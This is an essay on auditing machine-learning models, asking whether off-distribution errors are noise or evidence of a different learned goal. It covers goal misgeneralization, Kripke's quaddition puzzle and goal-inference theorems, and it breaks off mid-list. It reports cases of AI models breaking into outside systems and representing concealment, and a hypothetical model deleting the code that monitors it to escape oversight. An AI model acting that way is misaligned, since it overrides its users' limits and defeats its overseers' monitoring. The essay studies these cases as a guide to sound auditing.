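# Errors Outside the Training Distribution: Noise or Evidence of a Different Learned Goal

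## The decision an auditor faces

An auditor is anyone who examines a machine-learning model to judge whether people can rely on it. When a model gives a strange output on an input unlike its training data, the auditor has to decide whether the model learned the intended task and made a mistake, or learned a different task that looked the same throughout training and performed that one well.

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how hard it can be to tell noise from a different learned goal. The agent (the program that plays) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level.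 Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The auditor could write down "coin-seeker, failed to get the coin" or "end-seeker, reached the end". Both entries are consistent with the poor score and with every training level the agent played.

### Why the training record fits more than one rule

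A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the coin agent, the network acts in an environment and receives reward according to a scoring rule. An algorithm then changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers choose the scoring rule and the practice levels, but they don't write "go to the coin" into the network.

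The training distribution is the range of inputs the model trained on and how often each kind appeared. An off-distribution input is of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. The game generates its levels randomly, so a trained agent constantly encounters new layouts and can handle them, and a new level is not necessarily off-distribution. A level with the coin somewhere other than the end was off-distribution for the coin agent because it had never encountered one in training.

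More training of the same kind does not help distinguish between goals that earn the same reward in training. *CoinRun* (2023), a write-up of a similar experiment, describes agents that trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" were equivalent as reward functions, and the last level did no more to distinguish them than the first.

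Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training picks one function from a large family by how well it scores on the training data, so problems can arise whenever two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on that data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance (the weights start out random) and partly on inductive biases, the kinds of rule that a given network and algorithm learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect those biases to favour an unintended rule fairly often, because it may use simpler features or yield reward more often along the way.

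*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if both have exactly the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) on every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between U and some Ũ that diverges badly from U outside training, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. The paper proves that the method may then return an agent that pursues Ũ on new inputs. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't give a rate.

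Suppose a network learns to label code as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal on that data. The two goals lead to different labels when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is where people would most want the network's help.

The auditor cannot tell from the training record, however long it is, whether the errors are noise or evidence of a different learned goal. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty about people and adding machines, whose past answers always fit more than one rule. The only remaining options are to observe the model on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers, or to examine its internals.

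### Noise, systematic error and goals

Implementation noise is unsystematic deviation from the rule a model has learned. Language models produce some of it by design, since they usually choose each word partly at random. Imprecise weights add more. If the coin agent mistimes a jump once in fifty tries, and clears the same jump when the auditor reruns the level, the auditor can reasonably record the error as noise.

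A systematic error is a wrong output that recurs under conditions one can describe, such as missing the coin whenever it is away from the right-hand wall. Repeated attempts at the same input help to separate systematic errors from noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses such attempts to split a model's error into a consistent part (squared bias) and a part that varies from attempt to attempt (variance). The model's error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

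Hägele and colleagues also describe bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective", but an auditor should be slower than they are to infer an objective, because an error can be perfectly consistent without one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would presumably make the same mistake each time it was shown a fish with no hand in the picture, but it only outputs a label and does not steer toward any outcome.

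A learned goal is not just a regularity in a model's behaviour but an outcome that the behaviour is organised to bring about across varied situations. It may differ from the outcome the trainers intended. The coin agent is a candidate because it reaches the right-hand end in many different layouts, whatever obstacles are in the way.

Two more terms describe what can go wrong off-distribution, and Shah and colleagues illustrate both with one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start. In training it is often partnered with an expert bot that visits the spheres in that order, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

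- **Capability failure** is failure to achieve any goal on an input because the needed skill does not carry over to it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.
- **Goal misgeneralization** is competent pursuit of an unintended goal on off-distribution inputs, after training in which that goal and the intended one agreed. When the researchers swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, although those penalties were among its own inputs.

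"Follow the partner" is a proxy goal here, meaning an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. The upside-down agent again shows that an error can be systematic without being aimed at any goal, since the agent might well get stuck in the same spot on every attempt.

Shah and colleagues require fairly little to credit a model with a goal. On their definition, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting (roughly, a small amount of further tuning would be enough to produce it), while its actual behaviour fits some other task. They do not require that the network represent a goal internally. This makes the definition usable on any learning system, but it also includes cases where the evidence for a goal is thin. In one example, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown quantities to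 ask the user about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, the goal being to query the user at least once before answering. One could as easily call it a habit picked up from ten similar examples. Behaviour in that one setting fits both descriptions, and the stricter notion of a learned goal, which requires varied situations, would leave the case open until someone tried more of them.

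### Circuit descriptions, and setting errors aside

Because behaviour leaves room for doubt, auditors would like to find the answer in the network itself. A circuit description is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers produce one by breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. For the coin agent, it might list the units that detect the coin, those that work out its direction, and those that select the move. If such a description were true and complete, it would answer the auditor's question. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's aims include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in untested situations.

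Real audits already use evidence from inside models, though it is mostly weaker than a full circuit. Anthropic used tools that render a model's internal activity as words or word scores when it assessed several incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. It treated the results cautiously because one of the tools can produce confident text with no basis. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that similar tools picked up internal representations of concealment in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, during misbehaviour that looked innocent from outside. Anthropic was nonetheless fairly confident that the model had been attempting the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. The coin auditor has to make a very similar judgement, with less at stake.

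Descriptions of mechanism pose a difficulty because they idealize, which means the writer deliberately describes a system as simpler or more regular than it is. Someone who says that a pocket calculator adds is right to leave out what it displays when the battery is dying. Similarly, an analyst of a neural network states a clean rule and treats the cases where the network departs from it as noise.

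Treating departures from a description as noise is harmless for many purposes. But suppose an analyst studies the coin agent only on its training levels and describes a coin-seeking circuit. Her description predicts the agent's moves well because, on those levels, the same moves lead to the coin and to the end of the level. Then someone moves the coin and the predictions fail. If the analyst treats the failures as imperfect execution of a coin-seeking rule, she dismisses the best available evidence of a different goal, and later readers won't find it in her description. It is legitimate to treat departures as noise only after checking that they have no pattern worth describing, which is most of the work in a safety audit.

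### What hangs on the diagnosis

If the trouble is noise, repetition helps. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model to a set of science questions, and found that the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group while the bias stayed where it was. Further training of the same kind may also help, since the rule is already the right one and only needs sharper execution. (Redundancy has its limits. As the same authors point out, an agent acting in the world often cannot take a step back and try again.)

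None of these remedies would fix an end-seeker. A majority vote among ten copies of it would still favor running to the end of the level, and more levels of the old kind would still give it full reward for doing so. The remedy has to be training on levels where the two goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both found that such variety reduced or prevented the problem in the coin game. An auditor who labels an end-seeker's errors "noise" therefore leads the developer to choose the wrong remedy.

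The two diagnoses also imply different risks. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capability failure risks only accidents from incompetence, whereas an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The sphere-visiting agent is a small example. It got heavily negative scores by following the anti-expert, although standing still or wandering at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. It did worse than an incompetent agent because it was good at following. If this carries over to stronger systems, making a model more capable would fix a capability failure but make a wrong goal more harmful.

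An auditor starts without a dependable base rate for either noise or a different learned goal. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show models learning a different goal, so little can be inferred from those examples about how common it is. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason and act, the larger the share of their error that comes from variance, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Industrial accidents can still kill people, so a diagnosis of noise is not reassuring if the model runs something important.

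The consequences of misdiagnosing an error are easier to see with language-model agents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused (perhaps it was trying to make the system faster), a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs much more expensive protection. The post defines a mistake as harm the system did not realise it was causing, and misalignment as a knowing violation of the user's intent. This distinction differs from the one between noise and a learned goal, and it makes little sense for a coin agent, which has no evident grasp of what anyone intended.

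Auditors can err in both directions. The post collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that proved to have more benign explanations, often that the model had misread its situation. Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed in the opposite direction. In July 2026 the company described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pressed ahead recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. An audit form that offered only "random error" and "different goal" would have had no place for this finding.

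The auditor first states the standard that makes the output an error and writes down the rival explanations before testing any of them. She repeats the input to see whether the error is consistent, then builds situations in which the intended goal and the suspected proxy call for different behaviour. If the model is a language-model agent, she also changes its circumstances one at a time to learn why it acted. She turns to a circuit description only after these tests, tries it on unfamiliar inputs, and examines what it leaves out. To reach a verdict, she can use the standard in *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 study of such investigations, which relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody has direct access to the true reason for a model's action.

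## Choosing the standard that makes an output an error

Suppose a network was trained on addition problems in which both numbers were below 57. Given 68 + 57, it returns 5. The answer is wrong as arithmetic, but it is less clear that the network has made a mistake, because an output is a mistake only relative to some rule, and the training examples fit more than one rule.

The example adapts a puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's late remarks on following rules. Kripke wrote mainly about people and discussed calculating machines for only a few pages, but an auditor of neural networks faces nearly the same puzzle.

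### Addition and quaddition

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used the word "plus" for a different function, which he calls "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past uses of the word fit both functions. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of objects and then counting the combined heap. But she has only counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

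The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. More evidence would therefore not help her. He asks which fact makes 125 the right way to go on, and if she can't find one even then, he concludes that there isn't one. Kripke called the resulting view, that nobody means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable". An auditor doesn't have to accept it either, but the argument shows how much we assume when we call an output an error.

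*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models, with the training distribution in place of the person's past sums. The network that answered 5 could be an adder that breaks down above 56 or a quadder that works correctly. Suppose the auditor tries more sums and gets 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. If "breaks down" just means that the network returns 5 for those sums, the two descriptions predict the same output for every input and differ only in which outputs are errors. More inputs therefore can't separate them, whereas moving the coin in the coin game separated a coin-seeker from an end-seeker because those two descriptions made different predictions.

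### A disposition to make mistakes

A natural way to identify the rule a system follows is to look at what it is disposed to do, including on inputs it has never encountered. Kripke's adder was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her, and perhaps that disposition is the fact the sceptic wanted. This approach looks even more promising for a network, since anyone with the weights can run it on new inputs and see what it does.

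Dispositions are a difficult standard to use because people and machines are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer, even though we would want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong.

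Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives an example from outside arithmetic. On a dark enough night, a person will call a cow a "horse" if it looks enough like one. Under a theory that defines a word's meaning by how a person is disposed to use it, this is not an error, because "horse" then means "horse or cow". Boghossian adds that such a theory rules out error by definition, since whatever a person is inclined to say becomes correct.

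The same thing happens with a network. Once its random choices are fixed, a network computes a single function from inputs to outputs, and it never errs when judged against that function. By that standard, the coin agent that runs past the coin makes no error, and neither does the sphere-visiting agent that gets stuck with its view upside down. The standard can't help an auditor find errors, because every output meets it.

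Defenders of dispositions usually respond by counting only those a person would have if she were sober and rested and had as much time and memory as the sum requires. Kripke answers that she would give the sum in these conditions only if she already meant addition, so the appeal to ideal conditions assumes the rule it was meant to identify. If she meant quaddition, removing her limitations would make her answer 5 more reliably.

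Engineers make a similar appeal when they say that a network would have got the answer right with more training. They may be right, but more training on small numbers would only make a quadder quadd more accurately. Training on large numbers would produce 125 whether the network had been a broken adder or a quadder, because the new examples teach addition to both. A successful repair therefore doesn't reveal which rule the network followed before.

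### What makes a machine's behaviour a malfunction

Kripke also considers someone who points to a machine and says that it embodies the addition function. A real calculator has a limited display, its gears can slip and its wires can melt, so its full physical behaviour does not match addition. People dismiss those departures as malfunctions, but nothing in the machine's physical state marks them as such. Another designer could have built an identical machine to exploit the melting wires, and in that machine the melting would be correct operation. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer had in mind, so no one can determine its program from the machine alone.

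Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, reach the same view of artificial neural networks. They argue that one cannot measure right and wrong in the hardware, and that only an external objective makes one internal pattern correct and another incorrect. They compare networks to pigeons that experimenters conditioned to "diagnose" breast cancer. The birds have no concept of illness, and whether a bird has done well depends on the experimenters' criteria.

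A calculator's designer normally has a statement of the task, a program for it, and a physical device. An engineer whose calculator displays 5 can compare the device with the program, and the program with the task. A trained network comes with a task and a device but no program of this kind. The code its engineers wrote specifies how to multiply and add the weights, and contains no line about carrying digits. If a faulty memory chip corrupts a weight, the network departs from what training produced, which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But a network that answers 5 because of the weights training gave it has executed its code correctly.

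### Looking for the rule in the system

Philosophers have tried to find something in a system or its history that would make some of its behaviour correct and the rest mistaken. None of their proposals is generally accepted, but an auditor can use several of them.

Simon Blackburn defended idealized dispositions in 1984 by comparing a person to a glass. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, perhaps a person is disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for her to read in a lifetime. Boghossian at first thought that Kripke had not ruled this out. He pointed out that physicists know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true of ideal gases. He also warned that although a tortoise would overtake a hare if the tortoise were much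 bigger and faster, this does not give it the ability to overtake hares.

By 2015 Boghossian no longer accepted the comparison with the glass. The glass could reach Alpha Centauri physically unchanged, but a person who could handle numbers of any size would need, say, a brain the size of the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that with such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody thinks she has the potential to be world champion.

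This gives the auditor a fairly practical test. Switching off the random choice of words, or rerunning the network on more precise hardware, leaves the weights essentially unchanged, while retraining the network or adding layers changes the network itself. If a wrong answer disappears after a change of the first kind, there is some reason to say that the network had the right rule all along.

Jared Warren offered the most elaborate version of the dispositional reply in 2020. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, sets it out before attacking it. To deal with enormous sums, Warren appeals to composite dispositions: a slow adder who would die before finishing a sum is still disposed to carry out each of its columns correctly. To deal with mistakes, he counts only answers that meet these conditions:

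- **General:** she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of the relevant situations.
- **Stable:** checking and rechecking tends to produce the same answer.
- **Normal:** nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her thinking.

On this account, "+" means addition if the answers that pass all these filters match the sums. Guardo objects that the speaker also has dispositions to answer wrongly when drunk or exhausted, and that these are just as real. Even if the filtered dispositions match addition, Warren has shown only that his theory gives the result people wanted, not why those dispositions set the standard and the others don't.

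In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) challenges the conditions themselves. Oxygen also affects how a person answers, so something has to explain why its absence interferes with her thinking and its presence does not. To explain this, Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved. Berg also describes a person who quadds on every prime-numbered attempt at a sum and adds on the rest. Primes become rarer as the attempts continue, so the share of her answers that fit ordinary addition approaches one, and she meets the stability condition while following a deviant rule.

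The composite part of Warren's account applies well to networks. An auditor can test whether a network handles each column of a sum, including the carry, and then whether it puts the columns together. The filters apply poorly. With the random choices switched off, a network repeats a wrong answer as stably as a right one. And the training distribution is the obvious counterpart, for a network, to the conditions in which human thinking evolved. If inputs outside it count as abnormal, every off-distribution error becomes excusable, and the audit excludes the cases it was supposed to examine.

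The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, what she does with it on a given occasion. English speakers stumble over "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it follows rules they use every day, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky replied to Kripke that knowing a rule is not a disposition. A linguist who says that a speaker follows a rule is proposing a theory of how the speaker's mind is organized, which may be mistaken like any other theory. Kripke had already objected, in a footnote, that competence is a notion of what a speaker ought to produce, so it presupposes rule-following and cannot explain it.

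An auditor can adopt Chomsky's attitude without answering Kripke. She can treat "This network adds" as a hypothesis about how the network works, and form separate hypotheses about its limits of memory or precision. But if she blames enough failures on performance, she can save any rule. For agents, a theorem shows that the same behaviour fits many pairings of planning method and reward. She therefore needs separate evidence for a performance limit. If she blames the answer 5 on imprecise weights, for example, she should be able to show that greater precision changes it.

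The network's answer of 5 is most clearly an error when judged by its designers' intention, because they wanted it to add. A sceptic can ask what made them intend addition rather than quaddition, but that problem applies to people in general, and in practice the auditor can ask the designers what they intended.

A more practical worry is that developers' intentions don't cover every case. In Python, a plus sign between two pieces of text joins them, so "68" + "57" gives "6857". If a model trained for arithmetic answers 6857, its developers may never have considered whether that is acceptable. Berg makes the related point that a use of a word isn't a mistake just because it is rare. A speaker who nearly always uses "bank" for financial institutions can still use it for a riverside.

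Biologists speak of malfunction without assuming a designer. A heart that stops has malfunctioned because hearts exist today thanks to earlier hearts that pumped blood. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, use such selected functions to explain what thoughts are about. A related family of theories says that a person's words mean whatever she applies them to when her mind works as evolution selected it to. Boghossian objects that a mind working perfectly still makes mistakes. Someone who believes the only birds nearby are magpies will mistake a currawong (an Australian bird) for a magpie without any defect in his reasoning. To exclude such cases, the theory would need to describe a situation free of all the countless background beliefs that could mislead someone, and to do so without using the notion of content.

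Training resembles selection fairly closely, since it keeps whatever scores well. But the adding network trained only on sums of numbers below 57, where quaddition scored as well as addition. Training therefore does not determine which of the two functions was selected. They differ only on larger numbers, which is where the auditor needs an answer. In the coin game, one could argue that the agent malfunctions when it runs past the coin, because the reward was for the coin and running right survived only because it led there. That verdict is reasonable, but it uses a different argument to arrive at the designers' standard, and it does not help predict what the agent will do next.

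Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a physical computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute something, and that it miscomputes when it fails to perform that function. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), classify errors by the stage at which they enter, from specifying the task through choosing an algorithm to executing it. This is useful for ordinary software because it distinguishes a programmer's mistake from a failing chip. But both theories take a function or a specification as given. In a trained network, nobody wrote the stages between the task and the arithmetic on weights, so the classification covers errors in specifying the task and in executing the arithmetic, but little in between.

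The philosopher David Lewis agreed with the ordinary reaction to quaddition, which is that adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding does not. Machine-learning researchers who expect training to favour simple functions rely on a similar thought. But a function that looks simple to people may not be simple for a particular network, and vice versa.

A symmetry can make "going on in the same way" exact. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that rearrange or repeat the items in a list. Suppose the only known example is that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2], and that relabelling or deleting items must give the same result whether it is done before or after applying the function. Relabelling extends the example to all pairs, so the function swaps any two different items. For [2, 4, 3], deleting any one item must leave a swapped pair,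 so 4 comes before 2, 3 comes before 4, and the output is [3, 4, 2]. In this way, one example fixes the function for lists of every length. A quus-like rule that reverses pairs but leaves longer lists alone breaks the deletion requirement. Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could ask why anyone should require these symmetries, but their method makes a standard precise enough to apply to new inputs, which helps when the designers supplied only examples.

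### The intended task and the rule the network follows

An auditor can judge an output against the task intended by the people who made or use the network, or against the rule the network in fact follows. It is important not to confuse these standards. Any claim about which rule the network follows is a hypothesis about what organizes its outputs. Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact makes such a hypothesis true, but the auditor can settle for the hypothesis that best predicts what the network does on new inputs and what changes when someone alters its parts.

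Predictions on new inputs are necessary because a rule can easily fit observed behavior without having influenced it. Bikić and Mukherjee give the example of a person walking silently through a cemetery. She may be showing reverence for the dead, or she may have a sore throat. The rule "keep silent in cemeteries" fits her behavior in either case, so the fit doesn't show that the rule played any part in it.

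An output can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. The table describes a hypothetical network whose makers intended it to add but which actually quadds.

| Output | Judged by the intended task (addition) | Judged by the rule followed (quaddition) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 = 50 | Correct | Correct |
| 20 + 30 = 51 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 68 + 57 = 5 | Wrong | Correct |
| 68 + 57 = 125 | Correct | Wrong |

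The answer 51 is an error by either standard. The answer 5 fails the task but correctly follows the rule the network learned, which is the combination that goal misgeneralization produces. The answer 125 is the easiest to overlook, because an auditor who scored only the task would record a success, even though the network slipped in carrying out a rule that she would not want it to have. Similarly, an end-seeking coin agent gets the full reward if it happens to collide with the coin on its way right.

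Implementation noise is defined relative to the learned rule, so an auditor cannot call an output noise just because it fails the task. She first needs a hypothesis about the rule. Analysts who score circuit descriptions face the same choice of standard, since they can compare a description with the correct answers or with the network's answers.

Kripke's own solution to his puzzle helps explain the difference between the standards. He proposed that a way of going on is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. Barman and colleagues observe that this applies unevenly to models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about a fixed set of cases. They also point out that the community's practice determines which answer is correct without revealing what capacity produced it.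 The practice therefore defines the intended task but does not show which rule the model learned.

Communities make mistakes as well. Boghossian points out that if one person can mistake a cow for a horse in the dark, so can 17,000 people just like him, and that if truth were whatever they agreed on, the cow would be a horse. An auditor therefore has reason not to define the intended task as whatever the human raters said. By that standard, a code-labelling network that always gives the label the engineer would give could never be wrong. A usable task definition specifies what the makers wanted, the range of inputs it covers, and who decides the cases nobody foresaw.

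### Kripke's challenge as a test

Barman and colleagues chose addition for some of their experiments because the rule stays the same as the numbers get longer. They trained several language models to add numbers of up to a set length, then tested them on longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained on numbers of up to 15 digits scored 94.44% within that range, 0.10% on numbers one or two digits longer, and 0% on numbers three or four digits longer. The larger Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, scored 98.60%, 13.60% and 2.29% on the corresponding ranges.

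Barman and colleagues draw a distinction close to Chomsky's. They argue that if a model had learned to add, its accuracy should fall gradually as the numbers get longer, because of memory, precision and similar "performance issues". A collapse just past the training range suggests that the model learned regularities tied to that range.

The inference is plausible but not secure, because some performance limits are abrupt. A model that never learned to keep track of a sixteenth digit might fail at once on 16-digit numbers, even if it knew how to carry. One of the paper's results supports this possibility. The researchers gave another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, explicit markers that helped it line up the digits but told it nothing about carrying. Its accuracy rose from zero to 72.85% on numbers one or two digits beyond the training range, and from zero to 34.20% on those three or four digits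 beyond it. Perhaps the model without markers could add but lost track of digit positions, or perhaps training with the markers produced a different rule. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

Scoring answers as right or wrong measures departures from the intended task, but not whether the wrong answers are scattered or follow some other function, as a quadder's would. The collapse shows that the models fail at addition on long numbers, but not whether they are correctly computing something else.

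Other experiments in the paper come closer to applying both standards. In one, the models turned a word problem into a formula and then used that formula on a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It got 181 of the matching problems right at first, but only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the numbers. The later errors conflict with both the intended task and the model's own formula, so they look more like poor execution than a rival rule.

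Another experiment produced the reverse pattern. The researchers supplied a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked the models to write out every intermediate state. On 100 five-digit sums, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct answers, but only 24 of them came with a correct sequence of states. The other 66 were right as arithmetic and wrong as applications of the procedure. It would be hasty to conclude that the model was guessing, since the written states are outputs too, and it may have found the sum by some other reliable method while reporting the steps carelessly. At 35 digits its score had fallen to 39%, so whatever method it used did not extend as addition does. (The models in these experiments are well behind the best systems of 2026, and the scores say little about how well those add.)

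## Writing down the rival explanations

Suppose an auditor runs the coin agent on 100 new levels, with the coin in a random place in each. The agent reaches the right-hand end in 95 of them, wherever the coin lies. The auditor writes "ignores the coin" in her notes. Before she tests anything else, she should turn that remark into explanations that predict different results, because no test can count against an explanation that fits every result.

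### Four hypotheses

The agent may have learned to go to the coin but made a random error. It may lack a skill, such as picking out a coin against an unfamiliar background. It may follow a different rule that involves no goal, such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way". Or it may have a different goal, such as reaching the end of the level, and choose its moves to get there.

| Hypothesis | Same input again | New inputs | Inside the network |
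|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The error comes and goes | Errors are scattered, perhaps with more on hard inputs | The parts that do the intended task work, and the wrong output only narrowly beats the right one |
| Missing skill | The failure recurs, though its details may vary | The model fails wherever it needs the skill and achieves nothing else reliably | The part that should supply the skill is absent or gives wrong values |
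| Different rule, no goal | The same response recurs | The same cue produces the same response, even where that leads nowhere | A fairly direct route runs from cue to output, and nothing tracks an outcome |
| Different goal | The same outcome recurs, perhaps by different routes | The moves change with the situation and the outcome stays the same | Some parts track the outcome, or progress towards it, and influence the moves |

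Random slips poorly explain why the agent did the same thing in 95 levels, but they may explain the other five. The auditor should therefore allow for slips under each of the other hypotheses.

A model that lacks a skill and a model that learned a different goal can both fail consistently at the intended task, but the one with a different goal should succeed at something else. This is why *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on the proxy goal as well as the intended one.

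It is harder to separate a rule from a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do so by asking which description predicts a system's behaviour better. They describe a system as a device by listing its response to each input. They describe it as an agent by naming a goal and assuming that it usually makes a best move towards that goal. Each kind of description gives the observed moves some probability, averaged over all the devices or all the goals under consideration. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

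P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the moves under the agent descriptions and M_d their probability under the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured "device" by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by more than 900 to one. The calculation still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, so a system can count as pursuing a goal even if it does so rather badly.

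Two of their other results show how much the answer depends on the list of candidates. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The calculation did not include that goal, because the only goals on its list were the four balloons. An auditor who compares two bad explanations can also find that one scores much better than the other. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave "device" a 92% chance, even though both kinds of description predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each direction a one-in-four chance.

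In some cases the two descriptions are about equally good. One can say that a thermostat starts heating when the temperature falls below its setting, or that it tries to keep the temperature near the setting. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. The auditor doesn't need to settle that, as long as her two hypotheses make different predictions. At a dead end, the rule "move right and jump" would leave the coin agent pushing against the wall, whereas an agent seeking the end of the level should turn back and look for another way.

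Some goals don't predict any particular behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that collects black holes in a maze where every path leads into one. Wandering at random would serve this goal as well as any plan, so the mouse's movements are no evidence for it. The coin game has a mild version of this problem because its levels run from left to right, so an agent with suitable habits could reach the end without seeking it.

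Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goals can be more or less detailed. The auditor should list "reach the end of the level", "reach the wall" and "get as far right as possible" as separate goals if she can think of a level where they would lead to different moves.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that we can't tell from behaviour alone which of these explanations is true. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. Because people make mistakes, the method has to infer their wants and their mistakes together.

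The paper models a person, or any other agent, with three objects:

- A **reward function** R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. It represents what the agent wants.
- A **policy** π says which action the agent takes in each situation.
- A **planner** p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes all the agent's skills, biases and blunders.

The agent's behaviour is then

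π = p(R)

and any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is compatible with the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore can't help, much as more sums couldn't help in Kripke's puzzle.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So any behaviour is compatible with any reward. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no method of inference works better than others unless it assumes something about the problem.

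A helper that guesses the wrong reward function can miss out on a lot of reward. The regret of a policy is the reward the best policy would have gotten minus the reward this policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper adopts, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The observed behaviour is compatible with that reward function too, so the helper can't rule it out.

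Three of the compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour without explaining it:

- **(p_π, 0)** The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- **(p_g, R_π)** The reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
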